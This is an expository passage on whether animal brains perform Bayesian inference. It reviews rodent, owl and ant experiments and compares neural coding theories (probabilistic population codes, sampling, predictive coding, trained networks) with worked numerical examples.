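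Pisupati and colleagues found that their rats' precision was indistinguishable from the optimal prediction when the model let lapse rates differ between conditions. When the model ignored lapses, or assumed the same lapse rate in every condition, the rats seemed significantly better than optimal. Unmodelled differences in lapse rate may also explain the gain in Nikbakht's experiment. But Pisupati's rats were near-optimal only in the noise that remained after the model accounted for lapses. Their share of correct answers fell well short of optimal, because with a total lapse rate of 0.21 they got about one in ten of the easiest clicks trials wrong.

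Other rodent experiments show that a second sense helps, but they test optimality less directly. Gleiss and Kayser (2012), in *Audio-Visual Detection Benefits in the Rat*, found that rats detected lights faster and more accurately when an informative sound accompanied them, particularly when the lights were dim. In *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions*, 17 mice located sights and sounds, and their choices fitted a model that adds the visual and auditory evidence, as Bayes's rule adds log odds. The experimenters rewarded the mice at random when sight and sound came from opposite sides, so the mice could not have learned from reward how to resolve those conflicts. They could still have learned a tendency to respond to each sense separately and then added the two.

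### Why rats get easy trials wrong

Researchers usually attribute lapses to inattention or clumsy movements. Pisupati and colleagues tested whether rats lapse because they are exploring instead, occasionally trying the less promising response in case it is rewarded. An animal that is unsure which action earns a reward has good reason to explore.

In one experiment with five rats, the flashes sometimes came at 12 per second, so close to the boundary of 12.5 that they gave almost no information, while the clicks varied as usual. A rat could distinguish these trials from ordinary ones only by attending to them, so inattention should cause lapses equally often in both. But the rats lapsed more often when the flashes were uninformative.

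Changing the rewards helped separate inattention from exploration. If a rat lapses because it has not noticed the stimulus, a bigger reward on the right should affect its guesses at both high and low rates. If it is exploring, its lapses should change only for stimuli whose correct response now earns more. When Pisupati and colleagues raised the reward for correct "high" responses from 24 to 36 microlitres of water, lapses fell for high rates but not for low ones. When they cut it to 16 microlitres, lapses rose for high rates only. On interleaved trials in which a light marked the rewarded side, rats chose correctly about 99% of the time regardless of reward size, so clumsiness cannot explain many lapses.

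Each of the two reward changes was tested in only three rats, but the selective effects are hard to explain by inattention. These effects also make it harder to say how close the rats were to optimal. In a task whose rules never change, a rat that still explores after thousands of trials gets less water. Outside the laboratory, a source of food can run out or return, and an animal that never checked would do worse. Lapses that are mistakes under the experiment's fixed rules may therefore be a sensible policy for a rat that assumes the rules can change.

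### Expectations that disappear after an error

Mice that average their past actions draw the wrong conclusion from an error. *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions* (Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues, 2020) reports a different response to errors in rats. Ten rats judged which of two overlapping tones was louder. The correct answer had a 70% chance of repeating from one trial to the next in some blocks of 200 trials, and a 20% chance in others.

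The rats learned both patterns. After a run of correct responses, they tended to repeat their last choice in the repeating blocks and to alternate in the others. This tendency grew over 5 to 10 trials before levelling off. After a single error it almost vanished, however long the run had been. It came back after the next correct response, so the rats had not forgotten the pattern. They also responded faster to expected sounds than to unexpected ones after a correct response, but not after an error.

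An ideal observer would keep using the pattern after an error. With only two possible answers, an error reveals the correct one as surely as a reward does, and the odds that the next answer repeats it are unchanged. When the two tones were equally loud, a rat that knew which block it was in could have been right on 70% of trials in repeating blocks and 80% in alternating ones, while a rat that ignored the pattern would have been right on 50%. Across all trials, accuracy was 76% after correct responses and 72% after errors. The difference is a rough estimate of how much accuracy rats lose by ignoring the pattern, although they may also do worse after errors for other reasons.

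A wrong belief about the task does not easily explain this behavior either. If an error had convinced a rat that the block had changed, the rat would have needed several more trials to rebuild its expectation. Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues propose that the rat keeps its estimate of the pattern, and that a separate signal, driven by reward, determines whether the estimate affects the next choice. They ruled out the five-second delay after errors as the cause, because shorter delays had the same effect. In this task, rats learned a useful expectation but combined it with the evidence on only some trials.

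### Learning the best boundary from rewards

Animals can also reach an optimal boundary between categories by trial and error. De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) trained four rats to sort sounds into two categories (*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*). They varied how common each sound was, how often a correct response earned a reward, and how easily the rats could confuse the sounds. The rats adopted boundaries that maximized reward in every condition. A similar experiment with pigeons gave comparable results.

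The researchers compared three learning rules. An animal might move its boundary only after a reward, making the rewarded response more likely next time, or only after a missing reward, or after both. Rewards turned out to drive the learning. In its basic form, that rule is

new boundary = γ · old boundary ± δ

where δ is the size of the step after a reward and γ, slightly below one, pulls the boundary back towards neutral on every trial. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.04, the boundary settles where the pull and the steps cancel out, at four times the difference between the two responses' reward rates. If one response earns a reward on 40% of all trials and the other on 30%, the boundary settles 0.4 units from neutral.

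Under this basic rule, halving all the rewards would also halve the difference between the rates, and the boundary would move back towards neutral. The optimal boundary would not move, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the rewards. The animals' boundaries also depended on relative rather than absolute rewards, so the researchers built this into the rule. They also made the size of each step depend on how uncertain the animal was about the stimulus. The revised rule described both species well.

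The result is a good example of how an animal can earn near-optimal rewards with a procedure that never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. The animal still needs some estimate of its uncertainty to choose the size of each step. It would not pass the transfer test, because it can find a new boundary only by collecting rewards under the new conditions.

### Owls and ants

Barn owls, which find prey by sound, turn accurately towards sounds near the centre of their gaze but not far enough towards sounds at the side. In 2011 Brian Fischer and José Luis Peña showed that a Bayesian observer who expects sounds to come from in front would make the same errors. For example, with sensory noise of 10° and a prior with a standard deviation of 20°, a sound at 10° would seem to come from 8°, and one at 60° from 48°. Such an owl would make large errors at the side but be more accurate in front, where accuracy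 matters most for catching prey.

In Fischer and Peña's explanation, the prior is built into the owl's neural map of auditory space, where more neurons prefer directions in front than at the side, so the owl does not need to calculate it. If the brain estimates direction by averaging the neurons' preferred directions, giving more weight to the more active neurons, the surplus of neurons for the front pulls the estimate towards the centre. The pull is stronger when a poor signal spreads activity across more of the map. However, Fischer and Peña chose the width of the prior to fit the owls' errors and did not measure how often prey comes from each direction. The match with the neural map is therefore better evidence than the match with behaviour.

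Desert ants have much smaller brains, but they too can weight cues nearly optimally. A foraging ant keeps a running record of the direction and distance back to its nest, and also remembers how its surroundings look. In 2015 Antoine Wystrach, Michael Mangan and Barbara Webb let ants run different distances, then made the two cues point in different directions. They varied the distance because an ant's record gives a more precise direction when the nest is further away. An error of half a metre in the ant's position can put its direction home off by up to 14° at a distance of 2 metres, but by less than 4° at 8 metres. Errors in position grow on longer trips, but more slowly than the distance does.

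The ants relied more on their record the further they had run, by about as much as optimal combination predicts. A further experiment suggested that they used the recorded distance as a substitute for the record's reliability instead of estimating that reliability. On ordinary trips, distance and reliability rise together, so the ants get nearly the right weights without representing uncertainty. They would get the wrong weights only when distance and reliability no longer rise together, which an experimenter can arrange.

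## How neurons could compute a posterior

Desert ants and barn owls each seem to have a solution that suits one task. Theorists have proposed more general schemes that would let neurons represent a posterior for almost any quantity. In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), who include supporters of rival schemes, set two requirements for such a representation. A rule must link patterns of neural activity to probability distributions, and later processing must use the activity in the way the laws of probability require, given that rule. The first requirement is easy to meet. A scientist who knows how retinal cells respond to light can calculate a posterior from their activity, but that doesn't mean the brain does.

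### Probabilistic population codes

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many sensory neurons respond most strongly to one value of a stimulus, such as a particular position, and less to values further away. A neuron's tuning curve, f(s), gives the average number of spikes it fires in a short period for each stimulus s. The actual number, r, varies from trial to trial. Theorists often assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean:

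p(r | s) = f(s)^r · e^(−f(s)) / r!

In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed that this variability allows a population of neurons to encode a whole probability distribution on a single trial. If the neurons vary independently, the probability of the whole pattern of spikes is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log p(r₁, r₂, … | s) = Σ rᵢ · log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) − Σ log rᵢ!

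The last term does not depend on s. The middle term does not either if the tuning curves cover the range of stimuli evenly, because every stimulus then produces the same total number of spikes on average. As *The Bayesian brain* explains, dropping both terms leaves

log likelihood of s = Σ rᵢ · log fᵢ(s) + constant

Each spike thus adds the logarithm of its neuron's tuning curve to the log likelihood. If the tuning curves are Gaussian, with width w and a peak at each neuron's preferred value sᵢ, these logarithms are parabolas, and so is their sum. The likelihood is therefore Gaussian too, with

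mean = Σ rᵢ·sᵢ / N

standard deviation = w / √N

where N is the total number of spikes. More spikes make the likelihood narrower. A brighter image that multiplies all the tuning curves by the same factor adds spikes without changing these formulas, so neurons that receive the spikes don't need to know how bright the image was.

The table shows one trial in which a light and a sound each activate neurons with tuning curves 20° wide. Neurons tuned to other positions do not fire.

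| | Neuron preferring −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° | Total spikes | Most likely position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 10° | 5.8° |
| Hearing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 30° | 10° |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 15° | 5° |

The scheme attracted so much interest because it lets neurons combine two cues optimally just by adding spikes, as the bottom row shows. When the cues have independent noise, an ideal observer multiplies their likelihoods, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Since the log likelihood is a weighted sum of spikes, adding the spikes of the two populations adds the log likelihoods. Sight supplies 12 of the 16 spikes and so gets a weight of 0.75, as reliability weighting requires. No neuron has to calculate this weight, and the brain doesn't have to multiply two patterns of activity, as it does in the scheme that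 Ernst and Banks described for sight and touch.

One can simulate this by choosing a true position, reading each neuron's average spike count from its tuning curve, drawing its actual count from a Poisson distribution with that average, and applying the two formulas. Repeating this many times at different levels of brightness reproduces the thresholds and weights of an ideal observer, apart from occasional trials with almost no spikes.

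A separate population of neurons can represent the prior through its activity. In a choice between stimuli A and B, the starting voltage of a single neuron that adds up the evidence can also represent it. The chapter *The Bayesian brain* sets the strength of each input to log[f(A)/f(B)], where f is the input neuron's average spike count for each stimulus, and sets the starting voltage to the logarithm of the prior odds. If an input neuron fires 10 spikes on average for A and 5 for B, each of its spikes adds 0.69 to the log odds of A, which doubles the odds. If A is four times as common as B, the receiving neuron starts at 1.39, as though two such spikes had already arrived.

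### When adding spikes is not enough

Simple addition works only if the variability of spike counts grows with their average in a suitable way. The counts need not be exactly Poisson or independent. If the noise were Gaussian and the same size at every firing rate, a brighter image would strengthen the signal without adding noise, so each spike would be stronger evidence. The receiving neurons would then need information about the brightness to weight the spikes correctly. Addition also fails if brightness changes the shape of the tuning curves as well as their height.

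Removing an unwanted variable, which statisticians call marginalization, is harder still. To judge where an object is relative to the head, the brain has to add its position on the retina to the direction of the eyes. Both measurements are noisy, and the variances add. With the formula for the standard deviation above, the result should be as uncertain as a population that fired

N = N₁·N₂ / (N₁ + N₂)

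spikes, where N₁ and N₂ are the spikes for retinal position and eye direction. With 12 and 4 spikes, N is 3 and the standard deviation is 11.5°. The neurons therefore have to multiply and divide. Jeffrey Beck and colleagues showed in 2011 how they could do this by multiplying pairs of inputs and dividing by the pooled activity. Haefner and colleagues consider both operations biologically plausible. However, a network that uses every pair of inputs needs very many neurons, since 100 inputs form thousands of pairs.

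In another scheme, the distributed distributional code, each neuron's firing rate is the average of its tuning curve over the posterior. If a neuron's tuning curve is 10 at A and 2 at B, and the posterior probabilities of A and B are 0.7 and 0.3, the neuron fires at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6. Marginalization, or removing an unwanted variable, then requires only a weighted sum of firing rates, but combining two cues requires multiplication. Greater uncertainty reduces the number of spikes in a probabilistic population code, but spreads activity over more neurons in a distributed distributional code.

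### Neural activity as a series of draws

Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2002 that neural activity at each moment is a random draw from the posterior. József Fiser and colleagues developed this idea of a sampling code in 2010. Suppose a neuron represents how strong an edge is at one place in an image. Its activity stays close to one level if the image leaves little doubt about the edge, and varies widely if the image is ambiguous. In this theory, the variability that other theories treat as noise represents the brain's uncertainty. People can make decisions from a few mental samples even if the theory is wrong, because those samples need not correspond to the activity of particular neurons.

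A network can produce suitable draws by repeating a simple step:

new value = old value + a · (slope of the log posterior) + random kick

The number a sets the size of the step, and the kick is Gaussian with variance 2a. The slope moves the value towards more probable ones, and the kick stops it from settling at the peak. In the earlier example of estimating a position, the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement was 5 with a noise standard deviation of 1. For a current value z, the slope is

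(5 − z)/1 + (0 − z)/4

The first term pulls the value towards the measurement and the second pulls it towards the prior mean. With a = 0.08, the value moves a tenth of the way towards 4 at each step and also changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over many steps, the values average 4 and have a standard deviation of 0.92, close to the correct 0.89. Smaller steps would be more accurate but take longer to cover the same range.

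The main drawback of sampling is that it is slow. Successive values in this example are so similar that about 19 steps provide only as much information about the mean as one independent draw. If each step took a millisecond, 200 milliseconds of activity would give an estimate of the position with a mean squared error only about 10% above the optimum, but an estimate of the posterior variance that was typically wrong by about 30%. A brain that samples could therefore make good judgements quickly but have only a rough estimate of their uncertainty.

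Neurons that are either active or silent can also sample by a method called Gibbs sampling. The neurons update one at a time, and each becomes active with the probability that its feature is present, given the current state of the other neurons. Suppose either of two features, A or B, could explain part of an image, and the posterior gives 45% to A alone, 45% to B alone, 5% to both and 5% to neither. When neuron B is active, neuron A becomes active with probability 0.05/0.50, or 10%. When neuron B is silent, the probability is 90%. The two neurons therefore tend to be active at different times, and their activity has a correlation of −0.8, which matches the correlation between the two features in the posterior.

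Each neuron needs information only from neurons whose features bear directly on its own, which fits the mostly local connections of the cortex. But once the network reaches "A alone", it stays there for about ten updates on average, so it may take a long time to sample both explanations. Haefner and colleagues describe proposals for faster sampling, including networks that use rhythmic activity to move between possibilities.

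Once the network has produced enough draws, other brain areas can use them easily. They can ignore an unwanted variable by not reading the neurons that represent it, and they can estimate an action's expected loss by averaging its loss over the draws.

The strengths of connections to these neurons can store priors about regularities that rarely change, and feedback from higher areas can supply priors that depend on the situation. For example, a neuron in a higher area might draw the value "fence", which would raise the prior probability of vertical edges. Neurons that represent edges would then receive one input from the image and another from the higher area, corresponding to the two terms of the slope above. Their activity would also affect the next draw in the higher area.

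The sampling account predicts that spontaneous activity in darkness consists of draws from the prior, because the posterior equals the prior when there is no visual evidence. If the animal's internal model is accurate, the prior also equals the average of the posteriors over everything the animal normally sees. A neuron representing a feature that is present in 10% of natural scenes should therefore be active about 10% of the time in darkness, and also about 10% of the time on average while the animal views natural scenes. The same should hold for combinations of features.

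### Predictive coding

Without the random kick, the sampling formula becomes a simple version of predictive coding. In this scheme, higher areas send predictions to lower ones, and lower areas send back prediction errors, the differences between the predictions and the input. Some neurons hold the current estimate, m, while others signal the errors, each multiplied by its precision:

sensory error = (x − m)/σ²

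prior error = (μ − m)/τ²

new m = old m + a · (sensory error + prior error)

In the same example, with a = 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0, the next estimates are 1, 1.75 and 2.31. The estimate settles at 4, where the two errors are +1 and −1 and cancel. If blur doubles the sensory noise, the sensory error counts for a quarter as much and the estimate settles at 2.5. The scheme thus weights evidence by its reliability and finds the optimal estimate.

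However, the basic scheme gives the estimate of 4 without its standard deviation of 0.89. The two precisions in the formulas add up to 1.25, one over the posterior variance, but an area that receives only m cannot recover that number. If the posterior has two peaks, the scheme settles on one and does not indicate that the other exists.

Some versions of predictive coding do represent uncertainty, usually by treating the posterior as a separate Gaussian for each variable. Haefner and colleagues describe this as extremely limited because it ignores all dependencies between variables. Any scheme that treats variables separately has this problem. In the example with features A and B, it could represent the 50% probability of each feature but would imply a 25% chance that both are present, when the correct figure is 5%.

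### Networks that learn from correct answers

The mechanisms described so far have Bayes's rule, or an approximation to it, built into their design. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, tested whether an ordinary network could learn to do as well from feedback alone. Their networks received Poisson spikes from simulated sensory neurons, and the reliability of this input varied from trial to trial. A layer of simple units received the spikes, and each unit added up its weighted inputs and output zero if the total was negative. After each trial, a standard learning rule, which was given the correct answer but no probabilities, adjusted the connections to reduce the network's error.

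The networks were trained on nine tasks, including cue combination, causal inference, visual search and the categorization task in which the best boundary depends on the noise. With enough units, they came within 10% of the ideal observer in nearly all the main tasks, and within 15% in visual search. These percentages are based on root mean squared error for estimates and on information lost for categories. Observers that ignored differences in reliability did much worse in most of the tasks.

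Reducing the squared error moved the networks' estimates towards the posterior mean, as it does with a learned table of responses, but the networks also worked fairly well in conditions that were not in their training. Orhan and Ma trained a network on only 50 examples to combine two cues that were always equally reliable, either both weak or both strong. They then tested it with cues whose strengths differed by up to a factor of five. The network gave more weight to the more reliable cue, by about the right amount, and its error was 10.9% above the optimum. A network that had learned always to take a plain average would have done nearly as well in training but would have failed this test.

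This result weakens the argument that near-optimal behaviour must come from neural machinery designed for probabilities. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) explains why in general terms. The best action depends only on the observations, so a brain could learn to convert them directly into actions without computing a posterior. A general-purpose network with suitable inputs can even adjust at once to an unfamiliar combination of reliabilities, an ability that looks like strong evidence for Bayesian inference.

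Such a network can still represent uncertainty. Orhan and Ma took the middle layer of a network trained on two cues, fixed its connections, and trained a larger network to combine its output with a third cue. The larger network lost little information, which would have been impossible if the middle layer had kept only a best estimate. The layer had also kept most of the information about how precise its estimates were, although training had rewarded only accuracy. In some tasks, more reliable input activated fewer units more strongly. In others, the information about precision was mainly in the average level of activity. An experimenter who looked for only one of these patterns might wrongly conclude that the network did not represent uncertainty.

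Orhan and Ma's networks also handled inputs that the basic population code cannot. For example, contrast can change which speed a motion-sensitive neuron prefers, rather than simply multiplying its tuning curve. The networks still combined cues near-optimally with these tuning curves.

It is less clear that animals learn in the same way. Orhan and Ma gave a network the same sequence of categorization trials as a monkey, with the same amount of sensory noise. The network matched the monkey's learning curve, but only after Orhan and Ma had fitted its learning rate to that curve. Better evidence is that both first behaved as if their category boundary were a quadratic function of the noise, and later as if it were linear. People learned faster than the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had described the categories to them beforehand.

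Orhan and Ma tested transfer to new reliabilities, not to new priors or loss functions. Koblinger and colleagues argue that an explicit posterior would make it easier for an observer to adapt to new rewards, decide where to look next, and learn from experiences without feedback.

### What the proposals predict

The proposals differ most clearly in their simplest forms, which the table compares.

| Proposal | What happens when uncertainty rises | Correlations between neurons | Time needed | Effect of a new prior on early sensory areas |
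|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic population code | Neurons fire fewer spikes, and the variability that remains is noise | They do not represent anything in themselves | One short period can encode the whole distribution | None, if these areas encode the likelihood |
| Sampling code | Activity varies more around its average | They match the dependencies in the posterior | Accuracy improves with every draw | Feedback shifts the activity |
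| Basic predictive coding | Sensory errors have less influence | They do not represent dependencies | The estimate takes several steps to settle | Predictions and errors change |
| Learned network | It depends on the task and on how other neurons use the activity | No fixed prediction | One pass is enough if there is no feedback | No fixed prediction |

In practice, it is hard to distinguish sampling from population codes by their variability. If neurons are either active or silent, sampling produces variability much like Poisson noise. For example, if a neuron has a 5% chance of being active in each short time interval, independently of the other intervals, the variance of its spike count is 0.95 times the mean, compared with 1 times the mean for a Poisson neuron. Supporters of population codes often cite variability of roughly this size as evidence for their theory.

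Correlations are ambiguous for another reason. Even when the same image is shown on every trial, small eye movements and processing errors change the posterior from trial to trial. Neurons that represent the posterior will then vary together, whatever code they use. According to Haefner and colleagues, this pattern is similar enough to the one sampling predicts that a qualitative match isn't enough to distinguish the theories.

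Changing the prior is a more promising test. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, propose training an animal in two clearly marked situations in which different tilts are common. For faint images, they calculate that the two priors should have means about 30° apart and standard deviations of about 20°. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 20°, a measurement midway between the two means gives posterior means 15° apart. Neurons should then respond differently to the same image in the two situations if they encode the posterior, but not if they encode the likelihood. Priors much further apart would work less well, because the animal would rarely see the same tilt in both situations.

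Finding that the prior changes activity in early visual areas would count against the usual version of the population code, in which those areas encode only the likelihood. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* treats population codes more generally as a way to represent a posterior. Under that broader definition, early visual neurons could receive the prior through feedback and add it to their spikes. The experiment is therefore a more direct test of whether neurons represent a likelihood or a posterior than of whether they do so by sampling.

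### One population, two codes

A sampling code and a probabilistic population code can describe the same neurons. In *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018) proved this for a common model of primary visual cortex. In the model, the brain treats an image as a sum of small features, such as short edges, plus Gaussian noise. Each neuron represents the intensity of one feature rather than the orientation of the whole image, and its activity consists of samples from the posterior for that intensity.

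An experimenter who shows the animal a striped pattern at various orientations may still want to know what the neurons reveal about orientation. Let T(s) be the image at orientation s, Fₙ the feature of neuron n, x̄ₙ that neuron's average activity over many draws, and v the variance of the noise in each pixel. The average activity describes a reconstructed image, Σ x̄ₙ·Fₙ. The closer this is to T(s), the more probable s becomes:

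log p(s | activity) = −|T(s) − Σ x̄ₙ·Fₙ|² / 2v + log p(s) + constant

Expanding the square gives some terms that depend only on s, some that do not depend on s at all, and one that links the two images:

Σ x̄ₙ · hₙ(s), where hₙ(s) is the overlap between T(s) and Fₙ, divided by v

This is a sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by a fixed function of the stimulus, the same form as the sum of spike counts times log tuning curves. The neurons sample the intensities of features, and their average activity is also a probabilistic population code for orientation.

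For example, suppose one neuron represents a vertical feature and another a horizontal one, and the experimenter shows vertical and horizontal patterns equally often. Each pattern has an overlap of 1 with its own feature and 0 with the other, and v is 0.5. If the neurons' average activity is 1.2 and 0.2, the log odds in favour of vertical are (1.2 − 0.2)/0.5 = 2, or odds of about seven to one. The odds are the same whether the first neuron's draws range from 1.1 to 1.3 or from 0.2 to 2.2. The wider range represents more uncertainty about the intensity of the vertical feature but does not change the uncertainty about orientation.

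Making the orientation harder to judge therefore need not make these neurons more variable, so an experimenter who found no increase in variability could not rule out sampling. Finding a population code for orientation would not rule out sampling of features either. Shivkumar and colleagues add that the functions hₙ(s) depend on the images the experimenter uses. Another brain area reading orientation from these neurons would have to learn a different set of functions for gratings than for rotated pictures of houses.

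In 2023 Richard Lange and colleagues argued that this overlap arises because the two kinds of theory address different questions. Researchers who study sampling usually start from a posterior that the brain is supposed to compute and ask how neurons encode it. Those who study population codes usually start from the neurons' activity and ask what someone could decode about a stimulus from it. Both questions can have correct answers for the same neurons, particularly when the variable the brain represents is not the one the experimenter controls.

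Answering the second question cannot by itself show that the brain uses the distribution a scientist decodes. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) therefore proposes stricter tests for a probabilistic representation. The activity should reflect uncertainty in the same way whether it comes from blur, low contrast or any other source, and it should help the animal learn new tasks that depend on uncertainty. Neurons that responded only to contrast would fail the first test, even if a scientist could predict uncertainty perfectly from them in an experiment that varied only contrast.

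## What recordings show about uncertainty in the brain

Researchers can calculate a probability distribution from an animal's neural activity. To find out whether the animal uses that distribution, they have compared it with the animal's choices, the statistics of natural scenes and the priors the animal has learned.

### Predicting a monkey's choice from the width of a likelihood

In 2020 Edgar Walker, James Cotton, Wei Ji Ma and Andreas Tolias recorded from many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys. The monkeys did the task described earlier, in which two categories of tilted patterns have the same average tilt but different spreads. In the example given there, the best boundary between the categories is 6.6° when the noise is 3° and 8.3° when it is 5°. A monkey that estimates the tilt at 7.5° should choose the broad category in the first case and the narrow one in the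 second, so the best choice depends on the noise as well as the estimate.

The researchers trained an artificial neural network to turn the spikes on each trial into a likelihood for every possible tilt. They compared it with a second network, whose likelihood could shift along the scale of tilts but always kept the same shape. They made the comparison separately for each contrast, because a monkey could have learned one boundary for clear images and another for faint ones. Even at a fixed contrast, the full likelihoods predicted both monkeys' choices better than the fixed-shape ones. The researchers then swapped the shapes of the likelihoods between trials with the same tilt and contrast, leaving each trial's best estimate unchanged. This made the predictions worse, so the shape contained information about the choice that was not in the stimulus or the best estimate.

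Changes in alertness could produce part of this result. A drowsy monkey's neurons might fire less, which would widen the decoded likelihood, and the monkey might also guess more often. But guessing can only move its choices toward an even split. If the monkey took account of its uncertainty, then at an estimate of 7.5° it would choose the broad category on most trials with a narrow likelihood and the narrow category on most trials with a wide one. This reversal would be much harder to attribute to drowsiness than a general improvement in prediction.

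The result does not count against sampling, because the same neurons can follow both codes, as Shivkumar and colleagues proved.

### Uncertainty in human brain scans

In a related experiment in 2015, Ruben van Bergen, Janneke Jehee and two colleagues asked eighteen people to report the orientation of gratings while a scanner measured blood flow in their visual cortex. They modelled how the signal at each point in the scan depended on orientation and how it varied from trial to trial, including variation shared between points. They used Bayes's rule to calculate a probability distribution over orientations for each trial. When the distribution was wider, people's reports were more variable, even though the gratings differed only in orientation.

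That correlation does not show that people knew how uncertain they were, because noisier signals would make anyone's reports more variable, even those of an observer who always treated the signals as equally reliable. Van Bergen and Jehee tested this more specifically in 2019 using serial dependence, the tendency for a report to shift towards the previous stimulus. If people use the previous orientation as a rough prior, they should rely on it more when the current evidence is poor. For example, if the previous grating differed by 10° and the prior around it has a standard deviation of 20°, the best estimate shifts towards it by 0.6° when the current noise is 5° and by 2° when the noise is 10°. People's reports were consistent with this strategy, which requires some information about how noisy the current signal is.

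A later scanning experiment, *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023), tested whether the relationship depends on some directions being harder to judge than others. Wider distributions still went with more variable reports after the analysis accounted for this and for differences between people. The data were 157 times as probable with the relationship as without it. Head movements, eye movements and average signal strength did not explain the relationship.

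These controls make the result more convincing, but brain scans are a poor way to identify a neural code. Each point in a scan combines signals from a very large number of neurons, and the width of the decoded distribution includes noise from the scanner. The distribution may therefore change with the quality of the brain's information without having the same form as anything the neurons represent.

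### Activity in the dark

The sampling account predicts that activity in darkness matches the average activity during natural vision. Pietro Berkes, József Fiser and colleagues tested this in ferrets, whose eyes open about a month after birth. *Matching spontaneous and evoked activity in V1* (2009), an early report of the study they published in full in 2011, describes recordings from 14 awake ferrets between 29 and 151 days old. The animals watched a movie or sat in complete darkness while 16 electrodes recorded from their visual cortex.

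The researchers divided the recordings into 2-millisecond periods and noted which electrodes detected activity in each. This gives 65,536 possible patterns. They compared how often each pattern occurred in darkness and during the movie using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra bits needed to describe data from one distribution with a code designed for another. In mature animals, a code designed for activity in darkness would need less than 1.5% more bits than the best possible code to describe activity during the movie. The match was worse in younger animals.

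Similar activity in two conditions could arise simply because cortical neurons often become more or less active together, as Michael Okun, Kenneth Harris and colleagues pointed out in 2012. They constructed artificial data that kept each neuron's average firing rate and the number of neurons active at once but were otherwise random. For recordings from rats and cats, the divergence between two conditions was nearly the same in the artificial data as in the real data. Okun, Yger and Harris conclude in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013) that researchers must account for these shared fluctuations before claiming that the cortex has learned a model of the environment.

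Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same main title, reply that comparing two artificial datasets is the wrong test. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, and always together, both in darkness and during a movie. Artificial datasets that keep only each neuron's individual rate lose this dependence in both conditions. The two artificial datasets still match perfectly, which might suggest that the dependence was irrelevant. But the real activity in one condition diverges from the artificial activity in the other by 1 bit.

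Fiser's group made this mixed comparison with the ferret data, using Okun's method of constructing artificial data. The divergence did not fall significantly with age (p = 0.25) and remained above its baseline in adults. The match between the real recordings therefore involved specific relationships between neurons as well as shared changes in activity. Okun and colleagues accept this but question whether the match reflects learning. In a simulated network with random connections and no learning, the divergence between driven and spontaneous activity was 45 bits per second, and it rose to 74 when artificial data replaced the spontaneous activity. The same connections shape a network's activity in both conditions, so some specific resemblance should appear even without learning.

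Berkes, David and colleagues (2010), in *Neural activity as samples*, found that spontaneous activity in adult ferrets was closer to activity evoked by natural movies than to activity evoked by gratings or random blocks. The random network does not explain this difference, which is the best evidence in the study that the cortex is adapted to natural scenes. Later recordings from ferrets whose eyelids had been closed until the experiment suggest that both age and visual experience contribute to the match. It improved with age even without normal vision, but Fiser and colleagues report that visual experience made a significant difference in the oldest animals.

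The claim that cortex adapts to natural scenes is also weaker than the sampling hypothesis. A cortex that had only developed efficient responses to common images might show a similar resemblance, and the ferrets were not making decisions that could reveal whether their brains treated the activity as samples from a prior.

### Variability that falls as contrast rises

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, derived more detailed predictions from the sampling hypothesis. As in the model of visual cortex described earlier, each neuron samples the strength of one edge-like feature, here through its membrane voltage. An overall contrast multiplies the strengths of all the features. At low contrast the image provides little information about the features, so the posterior is wide and the voltage should vary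 widely. Rotating a grating changes which features are probable but hardly changes the uncertainty about them. Contrast should therefore affect variability much more than orientation does.

Spike counts usually vary more when their average is higher, so to test this with spikes, the researchers used the Fano factor, the variance of the count divided by its mean. For Poisson neurons it is 1 at any firing rate, so a simple Poisson population code predicts no change. In recordings from awake monkeys, the Fano factor fell as contrast rose, even when responses had matching average counts. It did not vary detectably with orientation (p = 0.47). Voltages recorded inside neurons in anaesthetized cats also varied less at high contrast, and their variability peaked only slightly at each neuron's preferred orientation.

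The model also explained why a natural movie shown through a larger window produces more reliable responses. The extra parts of the image lie outside the area to which a neuron normally responds, but they help establish the overall contrast, which reduces uncertainty about every feature. Orbán and colleagues set all but four of the model's parameters from photographs. They took one of the four from earlier research and fitted the other three to neural data, using the same values for all comparisons. This left much less freedom than fitting each result separately.

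In *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021) analyzed images and recordings from monkeys. They found that inference adapted to natural images could explain how the variability of V1 neurons depends on their average response and on the surrounding image.

However, variability can change in these ways without each moment's activity being a draw from a posterior. In the account of *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020), the strength of a neuron's response fluctuates, and the size of these fluctuations indicates how uncertain the stimulus is. If a neuron would fire m spikes on average and its gain, a factor multiplying its response, has a standard deviation of g, then

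variance of spike count = m + (g·m)²

With an average of 10 spikes and a g of 0.2, the variance is 14 and the Fano factor is 1.4. If higher contrast reduces g to 0.1, the Fano factor falls to 1.1 at the same average count. Sampling and fluctuating gain can therefore both explain a fall in variability, although the individual fluctuations mean different things in the two accounts.

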